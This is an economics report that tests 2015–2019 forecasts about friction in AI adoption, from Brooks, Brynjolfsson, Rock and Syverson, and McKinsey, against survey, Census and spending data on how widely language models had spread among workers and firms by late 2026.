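# Which arguments about barriers to AI adoption from 2015–2019 held up

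## What did the friction arguments of 2015–2019 claim, and how can they be scored?

Between 2015 and 2019, a number of roboticists, economists, management consultants, doctors and lawyers argued that artificial intelligence (AI) would spread slowly, however quickly the technology improved. They pointed to old equipment and the price of replacing it, regulation, the time it takes to retrain people, and the tendency of organisations to keep working as they already do. These obstacles are forms of deployment friction, which means anything other than a technology's own ability that delays its use. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through a population over time, usually follows an S-shaped curve: a few people adopt the technology early, most follow within a fairly short stretch of years, and the rest adopt it late or never.

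In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gave anyone with a web browser access to a kind of AI that hardly figured in those arguments. ChatGPT, like Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, runs on a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers in ordinary language. A user can type a request and get an explanation, a translation, a draft contract or working code from the same system, and needs no data or programming skill to start.

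Events since 2022 make it possible to check the earlier forecasts, but the check is hard because most of the forecasters had different machines in mind. "Spread" can also mean anything from having a chatbot on one's phone to running a company differently because of it.

### What "AI" meant to a firm in 2017

Most of the AI a company could buy or build in 2017 was machine learning, software that works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. To predict which borrowers would default, a bank fed the software several years of its own loan records, each marked with how the loan had turned out, and got back a model that scored new applicants. The model could do nothing else, and another bank with different customers could not simply use it.

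This put much of the cost on the adopter. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, whose paper on AI and productivity makes one of the main friction arguments, assumed that a firm would have to develop data sets, build firm-specific skills and introduce new business processes to use AI well. A firm using robots, the other familiar form of AI, also had to buy them, install them and fit them around its existing machines.

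The best measure of adoption at the time comes from the US Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey, which asked 850,000 firms in 2018 about the previous year. In *AI Adoption in America*, McElheran, Li and colleagues (2023) counted a firm as an AI user if it used at least one of five technologies in production: machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition, or automated guided vehicles (driverless carts that move goods around a site). Just under 6% of firms did. Machine learning was the most common of the five, used by 2.9% of firms. Voice recognition was most common in healthcare and legal services, where doctors and lawyers probably often used it for dictation.

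In the same survey, the share of firms using AI rises from 6% to 18% when firms are weighted by number of workers, because most firms with over 5,000 employees used some AI. The share that used AI in more than a quarter of their production was 2.2%, counting each firm equally. McElheran and colleagues also found that, within industries, firms in the top one percent by employment were nearly nine percentage points more likely to use AI than firms below the median. This pattern fits the argument that adoption carried a large fixed cost but doesn't prove it, because big firms may simply have had more places to try the technology.

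The Census Bureau now tracks AI mainly through its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). According to *The Emerging AI 'Révolution Tranquille' in America* (2025), the Bureau asks firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services in the last two weeks, and whether they intend to in the next six months. It defines AI broadly, as computer systems and software "able to perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence". The 2017 figure instead covers a year and a list of five technologies. The shorter period lowers the BTOS figure, because it leaves out firms that used AI earlier in the year and then stopped, while the broader definition raises it.

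### Brooks: code is quick, hardware is slow

In an essay of 2 September 2017, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has built commercial cleaning machines and household robots, listed seven "deadly sins" that lead people to mispredict AI (Brooks 2017). The seventh concerns the speed of deployment. Brooks began with an exception, companies such as Facebook, which can release new features almost hourly because the marginal cost of new code is "very very close to zero". Mistakes also do little damage, since the company can withdraw a faulty feature within the hour. Brooks complained that people in Silicon Valley had got used to this pace and expected it everywhere.

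Long-lived hardware slows the adoption of AI because owners have little reason to scrap a machine that still works, even when a more capable one is on sale. Brooks pointed out that many cars bought in 2017 will still be on the road in 2040, which limits how soon every car can drive itself. The US Air Force introduced the B-52H bomber in 1961 and expected to fly it until at least 2040.

The essay's factory examples rest on a somewhat different mechanism, which Brooks did not separate from the first. Factories run on programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that began replacing electromechanical relays in 1968. Engineers still program them as though they were wiring relays together. To change how information flows through a plant, consultants spend weeks studying the existing setup and designing a new one, and then tradespeople rewire it. One large manufacturer of the equipment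 told Brooks that it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years. Brooks had also seen factory PCs that still ran Windows 3.0, released in 1990, because they had done one job reliably for over two decades and nobody wanted to change them.

In these cases, the price of a new machine is a small part of the difficulty, since a new PC is cheap. Fitting anything new into a system that other things depend on takes time, and software can be as hard to fit in as hardware. The exemption for web code is therefore narrower than it first appears. It covers code that a supplier runs on its own platform, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, but not obviously a language model that a hospital wants to connect to its patient records.

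Brooks then drew a much broader conclusion than the cost argument supports. He wrote that "almost all innovations in Robotics and AI take far, far, longer" to become really widely deployed than people inside or outside the field imagine. His example was the self-driving car. Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich drove an autonomous van for 20 kilometres along a public motorway in 1987, and thirty years later nobody had deployed such vehicles at scale. Brooks thought real deployment might come four, five or six decades after that drive, or between 2027 and 2047.

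There are thus two Brooks claims to test. The narrow claim is that AI spreads slowly when it needs new equipment or a rewired workplace, which does not cover a chatbot in a browser. The broad claim is that nearly all AI spreads slowly, and rapid uptake of chatbots would count against it. Readers who quote the essay as a failed prediction usually mean the broad claim, while those who defend it usually rely on the narrow one. Brooks, who began publishing dated predictions in 2018, wrote the essay in response to fears of runaway superintelligence and a forecast that robots would take half of all jobs within 10 to 20 years, not with office software in mind. Brooks also did not think AI would stay unimportant. The first of the seven errors is overestimating a technology in the short run and underestimating it in the long run, and Brooks thought people were likely to do both with AI.

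### Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson: why the gains come late

The economists' argument begins with the observation, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2017), that AI systems were matching human performance in more and more areas while measured productivity growth had halved over a decade. The book version, published under the same title, makes the case at length (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019). US labour productivity (output per hour of work) grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 but by only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016. Productivity growth also slowed in 28 of the 29 other countries with comparable data.

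They considered four explanations. The hopes for AI might be false, as earlier hopes for nuclear power too cheap to meter had been. The gains might already exist but not be measured, since a free app can be worth a lot to its users and add almost nothing to GDP. A few firms might be capturing the gains and wasting much of them in the competition to get them. Two of the most profitable uses of AI at the time were targeting advertisements and automated trading, where one party's profit is partly another's loss. Or the gains might be real but late, because firms need time to install a new technology and reorganise around it.

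The case for the fourth explanation rested partly on ruling out the others. Several studies using different methods had found mismeasurement too small to account for the slowdown, and earlier decades had unmeasured benefits too. Profits had become concentrated, but nobody had shown that this destroyed enough value to explain the slowdown in national statistics. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a calculation to argue against the false-hopes explanation. The United States had 3.5 million people driving vehicles for a living in a private workforce of 122 million. If self-driving vehicles cut the number of drivers needed to 1.5 million, 120 million people could produce what 122 million had produced. Labour productivity would be 1.7% higher (122/120 ≈ 1.017), or about 0.17 percentage points a year over ten years, from this one application.

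They also tested whether a decade of slow productivity growth predicts another, and found that it hardly does. In US data since 1948, labour productivity growth over the previous ten years accounts for less than 1% of the variation in growth over the next ten (an R² of 0.009). This removes one reason for pessimism, but it doesn't show that AI will bring the next acceleration.

Only the lag explanation allows the hopes for AI to be justified while growth is slow, which was its main appeal. This also makes it hard to test. Slow growth in 2017 was equally consistent with the hopes being false, and the two possibilities can be distinguished only after enough years have passed for the gains to arrive or fail to.

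Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave two reasons for the delay. First, it takes time to build up enough of the new technology to matter. Integrated circuits existed by about 1960, but computers did not reach their long-run share of business equipment, about 5% by cost, until the late 1980s. Second, and they thought this usually takes longer, firms must make complementary investments in the new processes, skills, data and organisation that a technology needs before it pays off. Firms that install large enterprise-planning systems, which link functions such as purchasing, stock and accounts, almost always spend several times more on redesigning processes and training people than on the hardware and software. Brynjolfsson and the economist Lorin Hitt had earlier found that the productivity benefits of a firm's computer spending were small after one year and peaked after about seven.

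Retail was their example of a whole industry held up in this way. In the late 1990s nearly everyone could see that people would shop online. Online sales were 0.2% of US retail in 1999 and had only begun to approach 10% about two decades later. Sellers first had to build warehouses and delivery networks, and customers had to learn to trust online shopping. Meanwhile, out-of-town supercentres grew faster than any other retail format.

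The authors expected these delays to be longest for general-purpose technologies, which are used across the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Steam power and electricity are the standard examples, and they thought machine learning was a good candidate. A technology with larger eventual effects requires more changes around it before those effects appear. While firms make those changes, measured productivity may dip, an effect later called the productivity J-curve.

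### The precedent of the electric factory

Economists often return to the example of electricity. According to a November 2017 post about the productivity paper on the blog Conversable Economist, large dynamos existed in the 1870s, but innovations based on electricity made no large contribution to US productivity growth until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David had used this history in 1991 to explain why computers, too, were slow to show up in the statistics.

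This was because factories had been laid out around a steam engine or water wheel, which turned a long iron shaft running the length of the building. Belts carried the motion from the shaft to each machine, so machines had to stand where the shaft could reach them, whatever the order of the work. When owners first bought electric motors, many put one large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel. Later they gave each small group of machines a motor, and eventually they gave every machine its own. Only then could managers remove the shafts, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and run an assembly line through the factory.

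*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) followed this change from 1880 to 1930 and concluded that the energy savings mattered less than the greater output industry got from each unit of labour and capital. At least half of US manufacturing plants still had no electric power in 1919, about thirty years after the shift to the form of alternating current that made it practical, and the reorganised factory took up to thirty years to become common. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute this delay largely to established firms' skill in the old way of working. Managers who had spent their careers getting the best out of shaft-driven mills would have had to discard much of what they knew for an arrangement that was at first only slightly better.

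Both sources of delay slowed factory electrification, but one can occur without the other. Wiring thousands of plants meant building up the stock of the new technology, and rearranging them was complementary investment. A language model reaches its user through a phone or laptop the user already owns, so the first delay may be short or absent, but that doesn't shorten the second.

### McKinsey: half of all work activities by 2055

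In January 2017 the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey & Company, published *A Future That Works*, which estimated when work would be automated. McKinsey's analysts broke jobs down into about 2,000 activities and concluded that existing technology could automate about 45% of the activities that people are paid to do in the United States.

They distinguished this potential from what would actually happen, and named five factors that would set the pace. The first is technical feasibility, or whether a machine can do the activity. The second is the cost of developing and deploying a system to do it. The third is labour market conditions, especially current workers' wages, since cheap labour makes automation less worthwhile. The fourth is the economic benefit beyond saved wages, such as better quality or higher output, and the fifth is regulatory and social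 acceptance. Only the last four concern deployment friction, because they affect whether a machine that can do the work is actually used.

Combining these, McKinsey estimated that half of existing work activities could be automated by 2055, give or take 20 years. For the adoption stage, the full report drew on earlier technologies, which had taken roughly eight to 28 years from commercial availability to reach 90% adoption.

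Those numbers are more definite than anything in Brooks, but most of them still cannot be scored. The estimate of 2055, give or take 20 years, covers any date from 2035 to 2075. If adoption is counted from the release of ChatGPT, the historical range has it finishing between 2030 and 2050. A language model that had reached a third of its eventual users by December 2026, four years in, would be well within that range. Events could contradict McKinsey this early only if adoption ran ahead of the range, and showing that would require evidence of activities machines have taken over, not just of people trying a chatbot. Researchers can already test whether the factors McKinsey named have slowed adoption in the way it supposed.

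### Five claims that can be tested

The three arguments overlap, and none was written as a list of hypotheses. Sorting them by barrier gives five claims.

1. Infrastructure: AI spreads through an activity only as fast as owners replace or rewire the equipment and computer systems on which the activity already runs. This is Brooks's point about factories, and the economists' account of online retail waiting for warehouses is a version of it. It would count against the claim if people mostly used language models on devices they already had, or if organisations with old systems took them up about as fast as organisations with new ones.

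2. Capital cost: the expense of buying or building AI holds adopters back, and holds small ones back most. Brooks argued this for hardware, and McKinsey for automation in general. The gap between large and small firms in 2017 is the baseline. If that gap closed, or if individuals and small firms became heavy users while spending next to nothing, the claim would be in trouble.

3. Regulation: legal rules, and the public acceptance that McKinsey grouped with them, delay AI where they apply. Contrary evidence would be similar timing in strict and lax jurisdictions, or in regulated and unregulated tasks within one profession. A product that arrives in one country a few weeks after another supports the claim only feebly, given that McKinsey was thinking in decades.

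4. Retraining: people have to learn new skills, or employers have to hire people who already have them, before AI is of much use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted training among the largest costs of earlier business software. Mass use by untrained people would weaken the claim but not finish it, because people can use a tool and get little from it. The decisive finding would be that untrained users do as well with language models as trained ones.

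5. Workflow inertia: the large gains wait until organisations redesign how they work, which takes years and often fails. This is the centre of the economists' argument. It would count against it if firms that dropped language models into unchanged routines gained as much as firms that reorganised, or if national productivity jumped within a year or two of widespread use with no sign of reorganisation behind it.

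All five arguments claim that something delays adoption, so a technology's eventual spread doesn't refute any of them. Low adoption doesn't confirm them either, because some firms don't adopt language models simply because they have little use for them. A better test is to compare people or firms that face a given barrier with similar ones that don't. Such comparisons are scarcer than surveys in which managers tick their reasons for holding back, and a manager who ticks "cost" may mean that the technology isn't worth having at any price.

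The claims are also hard to test separately. A firm with old computers is often small, with little money and no training budget. If it doesn't use AI, at least three of the five claims could explain why.

### Four levels of uptake and four verdicts

Much of the argument over whether AI has spread "fast" comes from people measuring different things. We need to distinguish four levels: access, use, depth of use and economic effect. The factory example illustrates the differences, and a law office example shows how they apply to a language model.

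| Level | Electric power in a factory | A language model in a law office |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A power line reaches the building | Staff have a browser, and no rule or filter stops them |
| Use | One motor turns the old shafts | Somebody drafted a letter with it in the past two weeks |
| Depth of use | Every machine has its own motor, and managers have laid out the floor again | Lawyers use it daily for many tasks, and the firm has changed who drafts and who checks |
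| Economic effect | The plant makes more with the same workers and capital | The office handles more cases, or the same cases at lower cost |

Access means that a person or organisation could use the technology if it chose to. Use, or adoption, means any use within a stated period. The choice of period matters, as the difference between the two Census surveys shows, and so does who is asked. Many people use AI at work without their employer's approval or knowledge, which is called unsanctioned use, so an owner filling in a Census Bureau form may truthfully answer no when half the staff would answer yes.

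Depth of use has three parts: how often people use AI, for how many tasks, and whether anyone has reorganised work around it. These can vary independently. For example, a programmer may use a language model all day at a company whose procedures have not changed since 2019. Economic effect is a change in output, cost, quality, wages or profit that would not have happened without AI. It is the hardest of the four to establish because firms that adopt a new technology early tend to be ones that were already growing.

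A barrier then gets one of four verdicts.

- Held up: the barrier measurably slowed uptake, or still limits it. Online shopping in the 2000s would earn this verdict for infrastructure.
- Bypassed: the barrier still stands, but uptake went around it. An employee who uses a chatbot on a personal phone, while the office computers stay as they were, has bypassed the office computers.
- Shifted: the cost or delay fell on someone else, or came at a later stage than the forecasters expected. If a supplier builds the data centres and its customers buy no equipment, the capital cost has moved to the supplier without disappearing.
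- Undecided: the evidence cannot separate this barrier from other causes, as with the small firm that has old computers, no money and no training.

The old controllers, the licensing rules and the untrained staff all existed in 2017, and nobody seriously disputed that. People disagreed about how much these barriers would slow adoption. The scoring therefore has no verdict for barriers that never existed, and a barrier that slowed nothing because people found a way past it counts as bypassed.

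The verdict on workflow inertia can depend on which of the four levels is measured, even when the facts are the same. Inertia is no barrier to access, since a firm need not redesign anything for its staff to open a web page. If most employees of firms that have changed nothing have nevertheless taken up language models, inertia has been bypassed at the level of use, because people are using AI within the old procedures. But if they use it for only a few minutes a week, mostly to polish emails, while firms that have reorganised use it throughout the day, the claim held up at the level of depth. If the reorganised firms also show gains that the others do not, it held up at the level of economic effect as well.

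Going back to what each author claimed avoids choosing whichever level gives the preferred answer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues were explaining productivity statistics, so their argument should be judged mainly on economic effect, and a billion people chatting with language models would not by itself refute it. McKinsey forecast the share of work activities that machines would take over, which belongs under depth of use. Brooks is harder to score because "really widely deployed" could mean that most people use AI occasionally or that factories and hospitals rely on it, and Brooks gave no number that would settle which.

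## How fast and how deeply have language models spread?

By autumn 2026, about three in five working-age Americans used generative AI, two in five used it for their jobs, and a quarter of US employers told the Census Bureau that their business had recently used AI of some kind. Generative AI creates text, images, audio or video on request, so the term includes image generators such as Midjourney as well as language models. Other estimates of the share of firms using AI run as high as nine in ten. The estimates differ mostly because researchers asked different people and counted different things as use.

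### Consumers

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). On 29 September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users, equivalent to about one in seven people worldwide. That total may include people who use only OpenAI products other than ChatGPT. Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users by 28 October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026).

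The companies report these counts themselves, and adding them together doesn't give the number of people who use the products, because many people use both and one person can hold several accounts. Google's monthly count is also looser than OpenAI's weekly one, since it includes anyone who opened the app once in four weeks. Neither total separates personal use from use for work.

Surveys of individuals can make that separation. In August 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming added questions on generative AI to the Real-Time Population Survey, a nationally representative online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. They have repeated the questions every quarter since, usually with 5,000 to 6,000 responses. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work* puts personal use at 54.8% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 45.9% a year earlier. Use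 for any purpose, reported in the companion series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026.

A difference of a few points between two surveys means little, because the questions behind these series don't specify a time period and the early estimates have changed. Someone who uses generative AI hourly and someone who tried it in the spring could both answer yes to "Do you use Generative AI outside your job?" Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, first reported that 39% of working-age adults used generative AI in August 2024. Their series now gives a figure more than five points higher for the same quarter.

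### Workers

Bick and colleagues also ask employed people whether they use generative AI for their job. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, they report that 33.3% said they did in the third quarter of 2024, 40.7% in the last quarter of 2025 and 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which carries the survey's results, gives a lower figure of 40.5% for use at work in August 2026. Chance alone would not usually produce a drop of nearly five points in a survey of this size. Yet the share of adults using generative AI for any purpose fell by only one point, to 60.8%. Some people may have stopped using it for work but kept using it at home, or the mix of respondents may have changed. Use at work also fell by two points in late 2024 before growth resumed, so it is too early to say that it has peaked.

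Measured use is lower when surveys ask about a fixed period. According to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* (2026), the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

Other surveys of workers give broadly similar results:

- The polling company Gallup asked 23,717 US employees in February 2026 how often they used AI in their role. Half used it at some point in the year, and 28% used it daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026).
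- About 55% of US workers say they use AI on the job, in Census Bureau data that CBS News reported in *How much time does AI save at work?* (2026).
- In South Korea, Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 workers in May and June 2025. They found that 51.8% had ever used generative AI for work and 37.4% had done so in the past week.

By 2026, between two-fifths and just over half of American workers had used AI for their job, and roughly three or four in ten did so in a given week. The Korean result is useful because it comes from a different country and research team. The share of weekly users there was already as high in mid-2025 as the American survey found a year later.

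### Firms, as the Census Bureau counts them

The Census Bureau added questions about AI to its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) in September 2023. The Bureau divides a sample of 1.2 million businesses into groups of 200,000 and sends the questionnaire to one group every two weeks, so each firm receives it every twelve weeks for a year (Jeffrey Allen, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Federal Reserve Board note, 2026). In late 2025, about 20,000 firms answered each round, or one in ten of those contacted.

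At first the Census Bureau asked firms only about AI used "in producing goods or services". Alex Tabarrok reports in *AI and Employment* (2026) that 3.7% of firms said yes in September 2023 and about 10% did by late 2025. McElheran and colleagues found 6% for 2017, but their figure covered a whole year, so it can't be used as an earlier point in this series.

A firm whose staff used a chatbot to write advertisements or sort invoices could truthfully answer no to that question. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the wording to AI use "in any of its business functions", and the share of firms saying yes jumped to 17.3%. Based on the changes Allen reports, the rate rose from roughly 5% to 12% in manufacturing and from roughly 23% to 33% in professional services, which include law, accounting and consulting. Firms did not change their behaviour that much in a few weeks, so the old and new figures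 do not form a single trend.

Under the broader question, the share climbed steadily to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to a table of Census results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Firms had forecast this growth quite well. In the survey's winter round, they expected adoption to reach 22% within six months, according to the Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), and by July 2026 it was just under that.

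Large firms are more likely to use AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), averages the six rounds up to 4 October 2026 for each size of firm. The share using AI was 40.7% among firms with 250 or more employees, 33.5% among those with 100 to 249, and 27.9% among those with 50 to 99. It was between 21% and 24% in all four smaller groups, and slightly higher among firms with one to four employees than among those with five to nineteen. Among the largest firms, the share rose about ten points in eight months, from around 30% in February.

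The Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order by President Trump told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". As Willison shows, the new text explains that the term replaces "Artificial Intelligence", but it also replaces examples of techniques, such as machine learning and voice recognition, with examples of tasks, such as writing marketing material or computer code, which a manager may recognise more easily. A change in the answers could therefore come from the new name or the new examples, which might have opposite effects.

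So far the share saying yes has barely moved. Kent Applied's table shows 24.2% for the first round under the new wording and 25.0% for the next, which runs to 1 November. Shifts of that size are normal, since a different group of firms answers each time. But more respondents now seem unsure. Allen put the share of businesses that could not say whether they used AI at 10% to 11% in late 2025, and IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) put it at 13.9%. Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase.

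### Firms, as their spending shows them

Ramp sells payment cards and expense software to businesses, and can see which of its customers pay an AI company. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian (2026), reports that 56.8% of customers did so in October 2026. That is more than double the BTOS figure for the same month.

In *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, Ramp blamed this gap on the Bureau's old question about using AI to produce goods and services. Ramp was partly right, since the broader wording raised the official figure by about seven points, but Ramp's own index was then still nearly thirty points higher, at 46.6%. The remaining difference probably has more to do with Ramp's customers. Nathan Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, points out that they are a commercial sample of more than 85,000 businesses, whereas the Bureau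 samples firms to represent the whole country. Companies that use a modern expense platform are likely to be readier than most to buy other software.

Payments can understate or overstate AI use. As FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) explains, the index misses employees who use free tools or AI features inside other software. A company can also pay for subscriptions that hardly anyone uses. The index is better at showing whether firms think AI is worth paying for, and it doesn't depend on how respondents interpret a survey question.

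The table below lists the latest figure for each of the main US measures. The last row comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives.

| Population | What counts as use | Period | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18–64 | Generative AI outside work | None stated | Q2 2026 | 54.8% |
| Employed adults aged 18–64 | Generative AI for their job | None stated | August 2026 | 40.5% |
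| Employed adults aged 18–64 | Generative AI for their job | Past week | Q2 2026 | 39.2% |
| Businesses with employees | AI in any business function | Past two weeks | To 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |
| Ramp's business customers | A payment to an AI company | One month | October 2026 | 56.8% |
| Firms, employment-weighted | Any of seven kinds of AI | None stated | November 2025 | 78% |

### Why one survey finds 18% and another 78%

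Allen's note compares two US estimates from the end of 2025. BTOS put AI adoption at 18% of firms, while the Atlanta Fed's survey found that 78% of the workforce worked at firms that used AI.

The Atlanta figure is employment-weighted, meaning it counts firms in proportion to their number of workers. Suppose an economy has nine firms with ten workers each, and one firm with 910. If only the big firm uses AI, 10% of firms use it, but 91% of workers work at a firm that does. The United States is less extreme, but 95% of its firms have fewer than 50 employees, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employ 56% of workers. Allen thinks differences in the samples and in the unit counted are the most likely main reason for the gap.

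*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which came out a month after Allen's note, puts the BTOS result at 18% of firms, or 32% when weighted by employment. Weighting therefore accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points between the two surveys, or less than a quarter. Similarly, counting every firm in the Atlanta survey equally lowers its figure only from 78% to 69.4%.

That second comparison is not quite fair, because the Atlanta sample contains many more large firms than the economy does. But the survey also has results for language models alone, which can correct for this. Counting firms equally, 46.4% used them, and the employment-weighted figure was 54%. Allen observes that the rate was similar for firms of every size except the largest. Call the rate *x* for firms with fewer than 250 employees and *y* for larger ones. The smaller firms made up 72.6% of the sample and employ about 44%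 of US workers, so

0.726*x* + 0.274*y* = 46.4 and 0.44*x* + 0.56*y* ≈ 54.

Solving these gives roughly 39% for the smaller firms and 66% for the larger ones. In BTOS at about the same time, under a fifth of the smallest firms and around 30% of the largest used AI of any kind. Firm size can't explain this gap, because executives in the Atlanta survey reported about twice as much use as BTOS respondents at firms of similar size, even though they were asked about a narrower technology.

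Part of the remainder comes from wording. The Atlanta Fed showed executives a list of seven categories, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and "other", and a list tends to remind people of things a general question would not. A firm that uses robotics but no language models counts towards the 78%. Restricting the comparison to language models removes 24 points. BTOS respondents, by contrast, had to think of something their firm had done in the previous two weeks. Allen suggests they may also still have had in mind the older, stricter question, which the Census Bureau wrote to capture only significant use.

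The surveys also differ in who answers them. The Atlanta survey had 1,032 responses from senior executives, who may know more about their firm's plans than the people who fill in the Census form. Executives may also feel they ought to be using AI, and so report that they are. Even if every BTOS respondent who answered "do not know" in late 2025 had worked at a firm that used AI, the BTOS figure would have risen from 18% to about 29%, so Census respondents' lack of knowledge can explain only a little of the gap.

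The survey of workers helps to judge which of the two is closer to the truth. In November 2025, 35% of employed adults said they had used generative AI for work in the past week. But according to BTOS, only 32% of workers were at firms that had used any AI in the past two weeks, and plainly not all of them used it. Some of the difference may come from the self-employed and government staff, whom BTOS leaves out because it surveys only businesses with employees. Unless workers greatly exaggerate, though, many were using AI at firms that reported not using it.

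*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that when the Bureau asked firms whether workers used AI in their tasks, 23% said yes, compared with 18% for use by the firm itself. Weighted by employment, the figures were 41% and 32%. Managers seem to distinguish between the business using AI and an employee using it. The employee use need not be unsanctioned, since the managers who answered evidently knew about it. Allen doubts that unsanctioned use is still a major reason for the gaps between surveys, because executives themselves report such high adoption.

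The BTOS figure is therefore best read as the share of firms that regard AI as something the business does. The Atlanta figure is best read, as Allen proposes, as an upper bound on how many people have access to AI at work. International executive surveys need similarly careful reading. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. Nearly nine in ten respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said their organisation used AI regularly in at least one function, but Benaich notes that more than a third of them worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

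### How often people use it, and how much firms spend

In November 2025, 40.7% of employed Americans used generative AI for work, but only 12% had used it every day in the past week. The daily share grew by about a third over the year, at the same pace as overall use, so the typical user was not clearly using AI more often.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) matches answers from the population survey to detailed occupations and tasks, and calls current adoption "widespread but shallow". According to the St. Louis Fed's summary of the same title (2026), at least a fifth of workers use generative AI in more than 80% of occupations, but that share reaches half in only 40% of occupations and fewer than 3% of job tasks. People doing almost the same work therefore differ a great deal in whether they use AI, which a barrier common to the whole occupation would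 not explain.

Spending is even more uneven. Kharazian reports that the median firm in Ramp's data spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October 2026, less than one $20 monthly subscription. Among the top 1% of spenders, the median was $10,200 per employee. These top spenders are largely technology, finance and technical-services companies backed by venture capital, and they account for 80% of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. A count of paying businesses gives a firm in the top 1% the same weight as the median firm.

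### Comparison with earlier technologies

Historical comparisons often measure AI by its first use and other technologies by their full integration. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, collected several examples, including Devine's finding that electric motors took 45 years from their first use in a factory to provide 78% of industry's power capacity. That figure can't be compared with the share of people who have tried a chatbot, because a factory could buy one motor and still run almost entirely on steam.

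Office computers are a better comparison for generative AI because surveys have asked workers about both. Goldschlag cites Census figures showing that the share of employed adults who used a computer at work rose from 24.6% in 1984 to 49.8% in 1997. Generative AI went from 33% to 45% in under two years. Bick and colleagues count from the first mass-market product, which was the IBM PC in 1981 and ChatGPT in 2022. They concluded in 2024 that Americans had taken up generative AI faster than either the PC or the internet. Their tracker now shows that generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time the PC took. The starting date is debatable, since OpenAI had been selling access to an earlier language model since 2020. Counted from then, generative AI still took only a little over half as long as the PC.

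Industrial robots are a fair comparison for AI use by firms, because the statistics count any factory with at least one robot. An American plant installed the first in 1961, and Goldschlag notes that 12% of US manufacturing establishments had robots by 2021. About the same share of manufacturing firms told the Census Bureau at the end of 2025, three years after ChatGPT appeared, that they used AI. Some of them had probably used machine learning or machine vision for much longer than three years, but the contrast with the sixty years for robots is still very large. Electric power, which at least half of plants still lacked after about thirty years, also spread more slowly by this measure.

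The spread of language models looks least unusual when compared with that of other consumer software. Facebook took eight years to reach a billion monthly users, and Gemini took about three and a half from the release of Google's first chatbot. But Facebook grew when far fewer people were online, and Google could promote Gemini to people who already used its other products. Goldschlag points out that the share of American adults using social media rose from 5% to over 40% between 2005 and 2010, which is not far from the pace of generative AI.

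People used generative AI in about 5% of working hours in August 2026. This is the closest parallel, for depth of use, to the electric motor's share of factory power. Electricity supplied 9% of manufacturing horsepower in 1909, roughly two decades after it became practical, and 53% in 1929. Language models reached 5% sooner, but hours in which somebody consults a chatbot are a much looser measure than horsepower.

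Adoption by firms also still fits McKinsey's historical range of eight to 28 years to reach 90%. The BTOS share rose by nearly eight points between November 2025 and November 2026. At that rate, it would reach 90% in about 2035, about 12 years after ChatGPT's release. Adoption rarely follows a straight line, however.

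## What do businesses that do not use AI say is stopping them?

In autumn 2026, most American employers still did not report using AI. When the Census Bureau asks firms with no plans to use it why not, by far the most common answer is that AI doesn't apply to their business. Firms without AI mostly gave the same answer before ChatGPT existed. Few mention cost, and even fewer mention the law. In a survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, European firms instead most often cite a lack of expertise, and hardly any call AI useless. Most of this difference comes from which firms each survey asked and which answers it offered.

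### What firms said in 2018 and 2019

McKinsey's *Notes from the AI frontier* (2018) reports a February 2018 online survey of 2,135 people. Asked about the biggest barriers to AI, 43% named the lack of a clear strategy and 42% a lack of people with the right skills. The next most common answers were functional silos, meaning departments that don't work together (30%), and leaders who showed no commitment to AI (27%). These answers fit well with Brynjolfsson and colleagues' argument that organisation and skills would hold AI back.

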